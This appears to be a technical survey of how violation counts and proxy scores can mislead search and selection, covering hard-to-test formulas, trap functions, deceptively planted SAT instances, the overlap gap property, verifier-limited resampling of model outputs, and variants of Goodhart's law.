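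Claude, a language-model agent, was writing and testing the programs under a researcher's direction and needed a way to choose bases when the solution was unknown. One of its rules gave more time to the bases that had produced the candidates with the smallest violation. The program then checked more than five million candidates on a single basis without finding a solution. Claude replaced the rule with equal search budgets for all bases and used violation only to break ties. The new version solved three of four development problems with 90 variables. Claude also changed the search method at the same time, so this single episode doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the rule.

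### Formulas that are hard to test

Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, prove a result that rules out any general link between violating few clauses and being close to a satisfying assignment, even when each clause has at most three variables. The result concerns *property testing*, in which a tester knows a formula and must judge an assignment by reading as few of its variables as possible. The tester should accept assignments that satisfy the formula and usually reject those that are *far* from satisfying it, meaning that at least some fixed fraction of the variables would have to change. It may give either answer on assignments in between.

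Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that for some formulas with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n, every reliable tester has to read at least a fixed fraction of the variables. This implies that some far assignments break very few clauses. To see why, suppose that a formula has at most Cn clauses and that every far assignment breaks at least b of them. If a tester picks clauses at random and reads their variables, each pick finds a broken clause in a far assignment with probability at least b/(Cn). The tester can then reject far assignments reliably after kCn/b picks, where k depends only on the error rate we accept. It reads at most 3kCn/b variables, which would be less than the required fraction if b were large.

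By the theorem, it must read at least δn variables, for some fixed δ > 0. So b is at most 3kC/δ, which does not depend on n. However large the formula gets, some assignment far from every solution breaks at most this many clauses.

The paper's proof gives an even lower number. Ben-Sasson and colleagues build their formulas from independent random parity equations and show that every assignment that breaks exactly one equation is far from every solution. Each three-variable equation translates into four clauses, each ruling out one of the four wrong combinations of values. An assignment that breaks exactly one equation therefore breaks only one clause in the whole formula.

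The theorem guarantees very little for formulas of a practical size. With the constants in the proof, which Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to optimise, "far" can mean a difference on less than one variable in 10¹⁰⁰. The calculations by Verma and colleagues are more useful here because they show differences on more than a third of the variables in problems with a few hundred variables. The theorem is valuable because it covers every possible tester. In *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2026) still use these formulas as a building block when they need a property that takes many reads to test but is easy to check after reading the whole input.

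A formula can be easy to test even when its violation count is a poor guide to distance. One example is the chain written with the clauses "x₁", "not x₁, or x₂", "not x₂, or x₃" and so on. The all-zero assignment breaks one clause and is n changes from the solution. But a tester given the formula can work out that every variable should be 1, so it can read a few variables at random and reject if it finds a 0. *Testing Properties of Constraint-Graphs* proves that every formula in which each variable occurs at most twice is testable, which covers this chain, and notes that the result doesn't extend to three occurrences. The formulas from Ben-Sasson and colleagues have no such shortcut.

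### When few violations do mean a small distance

For a problem with n variables and at least one solution, the distance from an assignment to the nearest solution is at most n times the number of constraints it violates. This is trivially true, because a wrong assignment violates at least one constraint and no two assignments differ on more than n variables. A bound like this is useful only if the multiplier is much smaller than n and stays small as the problem grows.

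The best-known result of this kind for continuous variables is Hoffman's bound, which applies to any system of linear equations and inequalities that has a solution. The distance from any point to the nearest solution is at most a constant times the point's violation, measured as the total amount by which it misses the constraints rather than the number of constraints it breaks. The constant depends only on the system's coefficients.

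The constant in Hoffman's bound can still be large. If the variables in the chain can be any real numbers, each xₖ differs from 1 by at most the sum of the errors along the chain, which is at most the total violation V. The distance, measured as the sum of these differences over all n variables, is therefore at most nV. The all-zero assignment has V = 1 and distance n, so no smaller constant works. Hoffman's bound also doesn't guarantee that a whole-number solution is nearby. In Market Split, it can show that a real-valued solution is near the point with ½ everywhere, but not that a 0/1 solution is.

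A much stronger guarantee holds for the *linearity test*. Suppose a table gives one bit, f(a), for each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings a. The function f is linear if f(a) ⊕ f(b) = f(a ⊕ b) for every pair of strings, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Counting ordered pairs, there are 1,048,576 equations. Changing one entry of a linear table, other than the entry for the all-zero string, makes 3,066 of them fail.

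For this problem, the fraction of entries that must change to make the table linear is at most the fraction of equations that fail. If 1% of the equations fail, the table can therefore be made linear by changing at most ten entries.

The proof assumes two standard identities from Fourier analysis. For each linear function L, let c(L) be the fraction of entries on which f agrees with L, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the fraction of equations that hold is ½ + ½ Σ c(L)³. If c is the largest of the c(L), the sum of the cubes is at most c times the sum of the squares, which is c. So the fraction of equations that hold is at most ½ + ½c, which is the fraction of entries on which f agrees with the nearest linear function.

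*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (Trevisan, 2004) explains that the linearity test is an error-detection method for a particular *error-correcting code*. Such a code is a set of strings, called codewords, that differ from each other in many positions. If any two codewords differ in at least 2e + 1 positions, a receiver can in principle correct up to e errors, because only one codeword differs from the received string in e or fewer positions. A code is *locally testable* if a tester can detect strings that are far from every codeword by reading only a few positions. In the strong form of this definition, the probability of rejection is at least proportional to the string's distance from the nearest codeword, so the fraction of failed checks gives an upper limit on that distance.

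The main difference between the linearity test and the XORSAT problems is redundancy. The XORSAT equations are independent, so any set of them, even a single equation, can fail while the others hold. The linearity test has about a thousand equations for every entry in the table, and most of them follow from the others. If an equation is the sum of several others and exactly one of those fails, it must fail too, so fewer combinations of failures are possible. Adding the implied equations x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and so on to the chain has the same effect. The solution doesn't change, but the all-zero assignment now breaks n equations instead of one, and the number of broken equations is never smaller than the distance to the solution.

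In a related result, Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that random *low-density parity-check codes*, which are defined by parity equations with few variables each, are not locally testable. In these codes, any large set of equations involves many variables, even after shared variables cancel. This helps keep the codewords far apart, which is useful for correcting errors, but it also prevents a tester from combining many equations into one short check. Verma and colleagues borrowed part of their construction from the design of the same family of codes.

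### Eternity II

For many real puzzles, nobody can measure how far a high-scoring attempt is from a correct answer. In *Eternity II*, released in 2007, the player must place 256 square pieces on a 16-by-16 board so that the edge patterns match in all 480 places where two pieces meet. The best published board has 470 matches, or 97.9%, and nobody has published a complete solution to compare it with.

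A probability model of the puzzle estimates that there are about 14,700 complete solutions and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ boards with at most ten mismatches, all in the top four rows. That is roughly 10²¹ such boards for every solution. These figures are rough because the model treats edges as if they could move independently of their pieces. On two 36-piece puzzles with known solution counts, the model predicted 146 solutions for one that has 160, and more than twice the true number for the other.

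The score gives a lower limit on how many squares of the best board are wrong. Each mismatch involves two pieces, and at least one of them must be replaced or rotated to reach any solution. A piece has only four edges, so correcting ten mismatches means replacing or rotating the pieces on at least three squares. Without a complete solution to compare the board with, nobody can say whether about three squares are wrong or most of them are.

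## Why can improving the score lead a search away from the solution?

A search can improve its score at every step and still end up further from the solution than it started, even with a single variable. Suppose a whole number x must satisfy x² − 9x = 10 and must not be negative, so the only solution is x = 10. For these two conditions, the cost function that Lipparini and colleagues use is the difference between the two sides of the equation, plus the amount by which x falls below zero:

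| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 14 | 1 | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

A search that starts at x = 4 and changes x by 1 at a time lowers the cost at each of five steps, from 30 to 1, and stops at x = −1. Its distance from the solution grows from 6 to 11. A search that starts at x = 5 increases x instead and finds the solution.

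Here −1 is a local minimum. Its *basin* is the set of starting points from which the search ends there, which is every number up to 4. Local minima and basins depend on the permitted moves as well as on the score. A search that could also change x by 11 would get from −1 to the solution in one move. Lipparini and colleagues' solver has larger moves, including jumps between separate ranges of permitted values.

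### Plateaus and strict local minima

A *plateau* is a group of candidates that have the same score and are connected by permitted moves. For example, the formula with the clauses "z₁" and "not z₁, or z₂" has three wrong assignments, which together form a plateau. A search that accepts only improvements can't leave false–false. If it also accepts equal scores and chooses among the acceptable moves at random, it solves the formula from there in four steps on average.

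Larger plateaus take longer to cross. In the chain of 100 variables, where the first must be 1 and each must equal the next, the all-zero assignment breaks one constraint. A search can reach the solution by changing the variables to 1 in order, but the number of broken constraints stays at one until the last change. If the search chooses at random among moves that don't raise this number, it goes back as often as forward, so it needs 10,000 steps on average to reach a solution that is only 100 changes away.

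The planted XORSAT problems from Verma and colleagues have no plateaus. Each variable appears in three equations, and flipping it switches all three between satisfied and broken. If b of the three are broken before the flip, 3 − b are broken afterwards, so the total number of broken equations changes by 3 − 2b, which is never zero. When exactly one equation in the system is broken, b is 0 or 1 for every variable, and every flip raises the total to 2 or 4. Every such assignment is therefore a *strict* local minimum, meaning that all its neighbours are worse.

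The same holds for any wrong assignment whose broken equations share no variable. In the largest of these problems, 999 assignments break exactly one equation and 498,501 break exactly two. Only 2,997 pairs of equations share a variable, so 495,504 of the assignments that break two are also strict local minima. All of them are far from the solution.

Many local searches have a way to escape a local minimum. Adaptive Search, which Munera and colleagues use for magic squares, temporarily bars the variable it was trying to improve and resets some variables at random once it has barred too many. Escaping doesn't help much in XORSAT, though. If one equation is broken and the search flips one of its variables, two other equations break. They have only that variable in common, so the only move that lowers the number of broken equations is to flip it back.

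### Trap functions and deception

A *trap function* is an artificial score that improves towards a wrong answer over most of the search space. In a four-bit example, 1111 scores 4, and any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. Higher scores are better here. *Steepest ascent* always makes the single flip that raises the score most:

| Number of ones | Strings | Score | Where steepest ascent ends |
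|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1111 |

The search reaches the correct answer, 1111, from 5 of the 16 strings and ends at 0000 from the other 11. Starting from 1100, it improves the score twice but ends twice as far from 1111 as where it started.

When ten of these blocks form a 40-bit string whose score is the sum of the block scores, steepest ascent succeeds only if all ten blocks start in the right basin. The probability of that is (5/16)¹⁰, or about 9 in a million. A search that picks randomly among improving flips is even less likely to succeed. From a block with three ones, three of the four improving flips remove a one, so each block has a 1/8 chance of being solved. The probability of solving all ten is (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion.

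Goldberg (1987) introduced the term *deception* for problems like this in *Simple Genetic Algorithms and the Minimal, Deceptive Problem*. A genetic algorithm combines parts of high-scoring candidates, so it works well if the parts with high average scores also belong to the best candidate, which isn't the case in a deceptive problem. The eight four-bit strings that start with 0 average 1.5, while those that start with 1 average 1.125. Strings that start with 00 average 2, compared with 1.25 for 11, and strings that start with 000 average 2.5, compared with 2 for 111. Zeros therefore have the higher average when one, two or three bits are fixed, and ones score higher only when all four are.

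Some researchers then defined the problems that are hard for a genetic algorithm as the deceptive ones. Grefenstette (1993) objected in *Deception Considered Harmful* that deception is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem hard. One reason is that Goldberg's averages cover all possible strings, whereas a genetic algorithm works with a population it has already selected, in which the averages may be quite different.

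A search problem can be hard without being deceptive. Suppose one 40-bit string scores 1 and all others score 0. This isn't deceptive, because fixing any bit to its correct value raises the average score. But without other information about the string, a search has to try about half of all 2⁴⁰ strings on average to find it.

The ten-block trap, on the other hand, is deceptive but easy for a program that is given the block positions, because it can try all 16 patterns in each block. A program without the positions can still improve its chances by flipping all 40 bits at the end of the climb. This gives the correct answer whenever every block has ended at 0000, which happens from about 2.4% of starting points. Deception is therefore better understood as a mismatch between a score and a particular kind of search.

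### Planted solutions with misleading clauses

The same difficulty can arise in satisfiability problems. A simple way to make a formula with a known solution is to choose an assignment and then draw random clauses that it satisfies. With three variables per clause, each variable or negated variable in a clause agrees with the chosen assignment 4/7 of the time. With many clauses, a program can often find a variable's correct value by majority vote over the clauses that contain it.

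*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, 2004) reports that these formulas are much easier for WalkSAT than ordinary random satisfiable formulas. WalkSAT is a local search that picks an unsatisfied clause at random and flips one of its variables.

*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, by Jia, Moore and Strain, draws clauses with probability weighted by qᵗ, where t is the number of a clause's three items that agree with the planted solution. Setting q = 1 gives the simple method, and lower values favour clauses that the planted solution only just satisfies. At q ≈ 0.618, half the items agree with the solution, so a majority vote gives no information about it. The share falls to 47% at q = 0.5 and 42% at q = 0.3, so the vote tends to give the wrong value.

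Their formula for the chance that an assignment satisfies a random clause also shows what happens to the violation count. The table gives the expected percentage of broken clauses:

| Variables that agree with the planted solution | q = 1 | q = 0.618 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 14.1 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 75% | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
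| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random starting assignment agrees with the solution on about half the variables and breaks about one clause in eight, whatever the value of q. With q = 1, the percentage of broken clauses falls steadily as agreement rises from there. With q = 0.5, it peaks at about 55% agreement, so moving from the start toward the solution initially breaks more clauses. If the formula has 5.5 clauses per variable, correcting one variable at the start adds about 0.2 broken clauses with q = 0.5 and removes about 0.6 with q = 1. These are averages over random formulas, and individual variables can behave differently.

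Jia and colleagues gave WalkSAT up to 100 million flips per formula. On formulas with 200 variables, q = 0.4 and more than about five clauses per variable, it typically used all the flips without finding a solution. At 5.5 clauses per variable, its running time grew exponentially with the number of variables when q was 0.618, and faster still when q was 0.5 or 0.3. On the q = 1 formulas, it grew only polynomially.

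Other kinds of solvers also had trouble. For zChaff, a backtracking solver, the q = 0.618 formulas were about as hard as ordinary random ones, and the q = 0.3 formulas were somewhat harder. Survey Propagation, a method from statistical physics, solved q = 1 formulas with up to 5.6 clauses per variable, but at q = 0.618 it failed at 4.25, the same ratio as for formulas with no planted solution.

Formulas with low q and few clauses are fairly easy, probably because they have other solutions that disagree with the planted one on most variables, and reducing the number of violations leads the search away from the planted solution but towards one of these. Jia and colleagues conjecture that the other solutions disappear at a certain number of clauses per variable, which depends on q. All three solvers began to have difficulty at about the same number, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove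 it. For q = 0.5, Jia and colleagues' calculation shows that such solutions are extremely unlikely above 5.6 clauses per variable.

### Near-solutions in ordinary random formulas

Jia and colleagues built their formulas to mislead a search, but in *Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak*, Singer, Gent and Smaill (2011) found a related effect in ordinary random formulas with 100 variables. They ran WalkSAT 1,000 times on each formula and recorded the first assignment in each run that broke at most five clauses. They then used a separate exhaustive program to measure how far that assignment was from the nearest solution.

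WalkSAT reached these near-solutions quickly on easy and hard formulas alike. It then typically moved among assignments with one to ten broken clauses until it found a solution, and the length of this second phase varied greatly between formulas. The distance at the start of it was a good predictor of the total cost, measured as the median number of flips. Among formulas with the same number of clauses and the same number of forced variables, its correlation with the logarithm of the cost ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. Each extra variable of distance went with a cost about 1.2 times as high, so ten extra variables went with about a sixfold increase. (*Fitness-distance correlation* is a related measure that compares score and distance over a whole sample of candidates.)

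Singer and colleagues explain the long distances by the *backbone*, the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. An assignment that breaks three clauses is an exact solution of the formula without those three. If deleting a few clauses frees many backbone variables, some near-solutions may be far from every real solution. They call such a backbone *fragile* and measured fragility by deleting random clauses until the backbone had shrunk by half. Formulas that needed more deletions tended to be easier to solve. The correlation between the number of deletions and the logarithm of search effort was between −0.45 and −0.55 when the backbone contained 90% of the variables, and between −0.14 and −0.21 when it contained 10%.

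Fragility accounts for perhaps a quarter of the variation in log cost among the large-backbone formulas, much less than distance does. But Singer and colleagues also tested its effect experimentally, by removing clauses in a way that left the backbone unchanged but made it more fragile. The formulas became considerably harder to solve, even though they had fewer constraints.

### The overlap gap property

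A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two near-optimal candidates are either close together or far apart, never in between, and some pairs are far apart. The near-optimal candidates then form separate groups, and a local search that starts near the wrong group can't reach another in small steps without accepting much worse candidates on the way.

*The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) illustrates this with number partitioning, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with totals as nearly equal as possible. For 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best split has a difference of about 10⁻²⁹. Moving one number to the other group changes the difference by twice that number's size, and the smallest of the 100 typically has a size of about 0.01. Any single move from a nearly perfect split therefore makes the difference more than 10²⁶ times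 larger. Any two different splits of sufficiently high quality must also disagree on at least a fixed fraction of the numbers, so getting from one to the other takes many moves.

Researchers use the property to prove that *stable* algorithms fail. An algorithm is stable if its output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. Suppose such an algorithm looks for large independent sets in a random graph. We randomly redraw the graph one possible edge at a time until we have redrawn all of it, run the algorithm at every stage, and compare each output with the first.

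The distance between the algorithm's output on the first graph and its output on the current graph starts at zero. It must be large by the end of the sequence, because near-optimal sets in two unrelated random graphs are far apart. A stable algorithm can't jump across the gap in a single step, so at some stage its output falls inside the gap, where no near-optimal set lies, and the algorithm fails. This argument requires the gap to hold across the whole sequence of graphs, not just within each one.

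In sparse random graphs with a large average degree, the best-known fast algorithms find independent sets about half as large as the largest one. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, reports that stable algorithms can't do better. The first proof showed only that they can't find sets larger than about 85% of the maximum, and later proofs lowered this limit to one half by comparing more than two sets at a time.

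A similar limit holds for random satisfiability with K variables per clause, when K is large. Solutions exist up to about 2ᴷ ln 2 clauses per variable, but stable algorithms stop finding them at a number smaller by a factor of roughly K/ln K. These include algorithms that decide each variable from its immediate surroundings and algorithms that compute the answer with low-degree polynomials. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein, 2020) applies the same idea to shallow logic circuits and to Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient search.

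These proofs don't show that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, which isn't stable, solves random parity equations even though they have the overlap gap property. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) gives an example without special algebraic structure, which is to find the shortest path between two vertices of a random graph. Two near-shortest paths that shared half their edges would form a short cycle close to one of the endpoints, and such cycles are rare, so near-shortest paths share either all their edges or very few. Standard algorithms still find the shortest path quickly.

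Li and Schramm also point out that the usual proofs rule out only algorithms that succeed with extremely high probability. For shortest paths, they construct a polynomial method that usually succeeds, although the gap rules out near-certain success for lower-degree polynomials. For other problems, including independent sets, newer work also rules out some algorithms that succeed less reliably.

### n-queens and Sudoku

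In some problems, the violation count guides a search very well. One is the *n-queens* problem, which is to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. The *min-conflicts* method keeps one queen in each column. At each step, it picks a queen that is under attack and moves it to the square in its column with the fewest attackers, breaking ties at random.

Minton, Johnston and colleagues (1992) report in *Minimizing Conflicts* that this takes about 50 moves on average for a million queens, starting from a board filled greedily. In this problem, then, a near-solution is close to a solution. The starting board typically differs from the solution in the positions of at most about 50 queens, or 0.005% of them.

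The count still has local minima and plateaus on small boards. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a search that always makes the best improving move solves only 14% of random eight-queens starting positions. Allowing up to 100 consecutive moves that leave the count unchanged raises this to 94%, so most of the failed searches had stopped on a plateau they could leave.

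Simulated annealing can also leave a local minimum that isn't too deep. If a move raises the cost by Δ, the algorithm accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the run. *Metaheuristics Can Solve Sudoku Puzzles* (Lewis, 2007) uses this method. The program fills every three-by-three box with each digit once, then swaps pairs of non-clue cells within a box. The cost is the number of digits missing from each row and column, summed over all 18 rows and columns.

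A swap affects at most two rows and two columns and changes the number of missing digits in each by at most one, so it raises the cost by at most 4. At T = 0.5, the program accepts a rise of 1 about 13.5% of the time and a rise of 4 about 0.03% of the time.

Lewis's program solved ordinary newspaper puzzles. On larger grids, it had the most difficulty when the number of clues was intermediate, because puzzles with few clues have many solutions and those with many clues leave few cells to fill. Results also vary with the choice of puzzles, as they did for Chi and Lange's annealing program.

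### What separates the easy cases from the hard ones

Having many solutions often makes a problem easier for local search, but not always. In Singer and colleagues' formulas, the number of solutions correlated strongly with search effort when only 10% of the variables belonged to the backbone (between −0.77 and −0.80 on logarithmic scales), but weakly when 90% did (between −0.06 and −0.13). Singer and colleagues suggest that with a large backbone, all the solutions lie in one small region, so the main difficulty is reaching that region and the number of solutions inside it makes little difference.

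A problem can also be easy even if nearly all its solutions are isolated. In the *symmetric binary perceptron*, the task is to choose signs for variables so that many random weighted sums all stay within a fixed range. Almost every solution is far from all the others, even when there are few constraints. Yet Gamarnik reports that algorithms can solve the problem when there are few enough constraints. The algorithms probably reach unusual solutions, so the position of a typical solution doesn't reliably predict what a search will find.

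The choice of score and candidates can matter just as much. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (Koehler and Shin, 2025) compares two versions of the problem. In the first, a candidate is a single path from the start to the destination, and its score is its length. This version has the overlap gap, and the paper shows that it has barriers that stop natural random local searches. In the second, a candidate is a tree that connects the start to every vertex, and its score is the sum of the distances from the start to all vertices along the tree. This version does not have the overlap gap.

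Local search provably works for the tree version. If a vertex v is a neighbour of a vertex u in the graph, and v's distance from the start along the tree is more than one step greater than u's, then moving v from its parent to u shortens the route to v and to everything beyond it, so the score improves. If no such pair exists, the tree distance rises by at most one along each edge of the graph. A vertex that is L steps from the start in the graph then has a tree distance of at most L, so every route in the tree is already a shortest path. The tree score therefore has no wrong local minima. A shortcut to a vertex off the current path doesn't change the path score, but it improves the tree score immediately and can later become part of the route to the destination.

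## Why does stronger selection favour the proxy's errors?

A candidate can get a good score because it is correct or because the score is wrong. A search that keeps only the best-scoring candidates keeps both kinds, and when correct candidates are rare, most of those it keeps may be incorrect. This happens even if a program draws candidates at random and throws away those with poor scores, so it doesn't require a misleading path through the search space, as in a trap function, or anyone trying to cheat.

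### Rare correct answers

Suppose a check accepts every correct candidate and 2% of the wrong ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 candidates:

| Share correct before the check | Correct candidates that pass | Wrong candidates that pass | Share correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 1,600 | 93% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |

In every row, a correct candidate is 50 times as likely to pass the check as a wrong one, so passing multiplies the odds of being correct by 50. In the last row, the odds start at 1 to 999 and end at about 1 to 20. A check that looks reliable on easy problems can therefore pass mostly wrong candidates on hard ones.

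Drawing candidates until one passes doesn't raise this share. Every draw has the same chances, so in the last row the first candidate to pass has a 5% probability of being correct, however many draws it takes. More draws only make it more likely that something passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the probability that N draws yield a correct answer as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a is the share of draws that are both correct and accepted, and s is the share that are accepted.

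When 0.1% of candidates are correct, ten draws include a correct one 1.0% of the time, and the program returns a correct one almost as often, 0.9% of the time. A thousand draws include a correct candidate 63% of the time, but the program returns one only 4.8% of the time.

### Resampling programs and proofs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling in language models that write code. For two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, they used the original unit tests as the check and much larger test suites as the standard of correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many attempts it gets. This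 was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula because the formula applies to one task at a time, and the tasks differ in difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy and 42% as hard. The model's programs were right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs.

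With these numbers, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one, at every attempt. Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises from 16% at the first attempt to 42% at the second and 58% at the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good, even if we ignore the computing time it uses.

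In the actual data, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some model families, and the researchers could not find a reason.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The error rate also rose when two language models judged the answers, but it was much lower, at 24% and 13% in the last group, so replacing the experts with another automatic check would have hidden much of the problem.

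A low pass rate is a warning that many of the passing answers may be wrong. If a check accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, only 2% of the passing answers are wrong when half of all attempts at a problem pass. That share rises to 14% when one attempt in eight passes, and to 80% when one in forty does.

### What later work changes

The 2% in these examples depends on which wrong answers a program draws. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 result, but they plotted a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve.

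A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

Checking each answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar used data in which eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of using a single call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Repetition did help on GPQA, a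 set of science questions, where nine calls lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

If the check gives a graded score, a program can also raise the pass mark. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as the pass mark rises, accuracy on a single question approaches a limit. The limit depends on how often the model is right and how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. If 1% of answers are correct and this ratio is 50, the limit is 34%, the same as for the 2% check. A ratio of 1,000 gives 91%. If some correct answers get a score that no wrong answer gets, the limit is 100%. So the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe is fixed only if the check and its pass mark stay the same.

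Results from a few draws don't reveal this ratio. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results can be followed by an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. On one grade-school maths problem, different checks gave similar accuracy at first, but their accuracy later diverged.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways selecting for a score can fail to select for the truth.

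*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any score is then true value and half is error. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is error. Selecting on the true value directly would give a true value of about 3.2. Stronger selection increases both the error and the true value of the selected candidate.

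Noise also makes the selected candidate look better than it is. Suppose a program judges each assignment for a 1,000-clause formula by testing 100 clauses picked at random. If it tries 1,000 assignments that each break 125 clauses, the best-looking one will typically break only three or four of the 100 tested, so the program will estimate that it breaks 30 or 40 in the whole formula. The program loses nothing by choosing that assignment, since all are equally good, but its estimate is far too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this *the optimiser's curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for whichever candidate looks best is too favourable on average.

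One can correct for this by shrinking each score towards the average, with noisier scores shrunk more. When the noise varies between candidates, shrinking can change which one ranks first. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 5 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1.25.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the score correlates with correctness among ordinary candidates but not among those with the best scores. For example, a Sudoku search that minimises repeated digits and can erase digits favours nearly empty grids, because they have the fewest repeats.

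*Causal* Goodhart arises when the score correlates with correctness but doesn't affect it. Suppose a programmer notices that runs with few violations after 1,000 steps usually end in a solution. Both may happen because the puzzle is easy. If the programmer makes the early steps greedier to lower that count, the hard puzzles won't become any easier.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone who knows the scoring rule and has a different aim from whoever set it. If a contest ranks solvers by how many published puzzles they solve, an entrant can win by storing the answers in the solver. An ordinary local search has no such participant, so only the other three mechanisms apply to it.

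### Heavy-tailed errors

Stronger selection always helps when the errors are normally distributed. It can stop helping if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the score is the true value plus an independent error. They keep only the top-scoring fraction and study how the correlation between score and true value within it changes as the fraction shrinks. They call the result *weak* Goodhart if the correlation goes to zero and *strong* Goodhart if it becomes negative.

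One of their cases has true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate with true value g needs an error of at least m − g to pass a threshold m. If errors are exponentially distributed with average 1/λ and the threshold is above 1, the probability of this is e^(−λ(m−g)). A candidate with a true value of 1 is then e^λ times as likely to pass as one with a true value of 0, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold further doesn't change the mix of candidates that pass, so their average true value levels off, at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if the average error is 1.

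With a *power-law* error, even this advantage disappears. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^(−2.5). A candidate with a true value of 1 is then 5.7 times as likely as one with a true value of 0 to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at a threshold of 10 and 1.03 times at 100. As the threshold increases, the average true value of the candidates that pass rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random pick. Strong Goodhart in this case means that further selection loses what earlier selection gained, but does not make the result worse than no selection.

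If the true value and the error both follow power laws, the correlation approaches 1 when the true value has the heavier tail and turns negative when the error does.

The result can be much worse if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail where the true value is lower. As the proxy threshold for selection rises, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

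Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption throughout. If the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of the selected candidates grows in proportion to the threshold, at the rate (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which makes this rate positive. Dependence therefore changes how fast the average true value rises with the threshold, but does not make it fall.

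In their heavy-tailed example, stronger selection pushes the average true value toward 0. The true value averages 1 across all candidates, and large errors occur almost only when it is close to 0. In one version, candidates with an error above x have an average true value of 1/x². High scores come mainly from large errors, so candidates that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. A lighter tail makes the true value fall faster in this example, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how selection affects true value.

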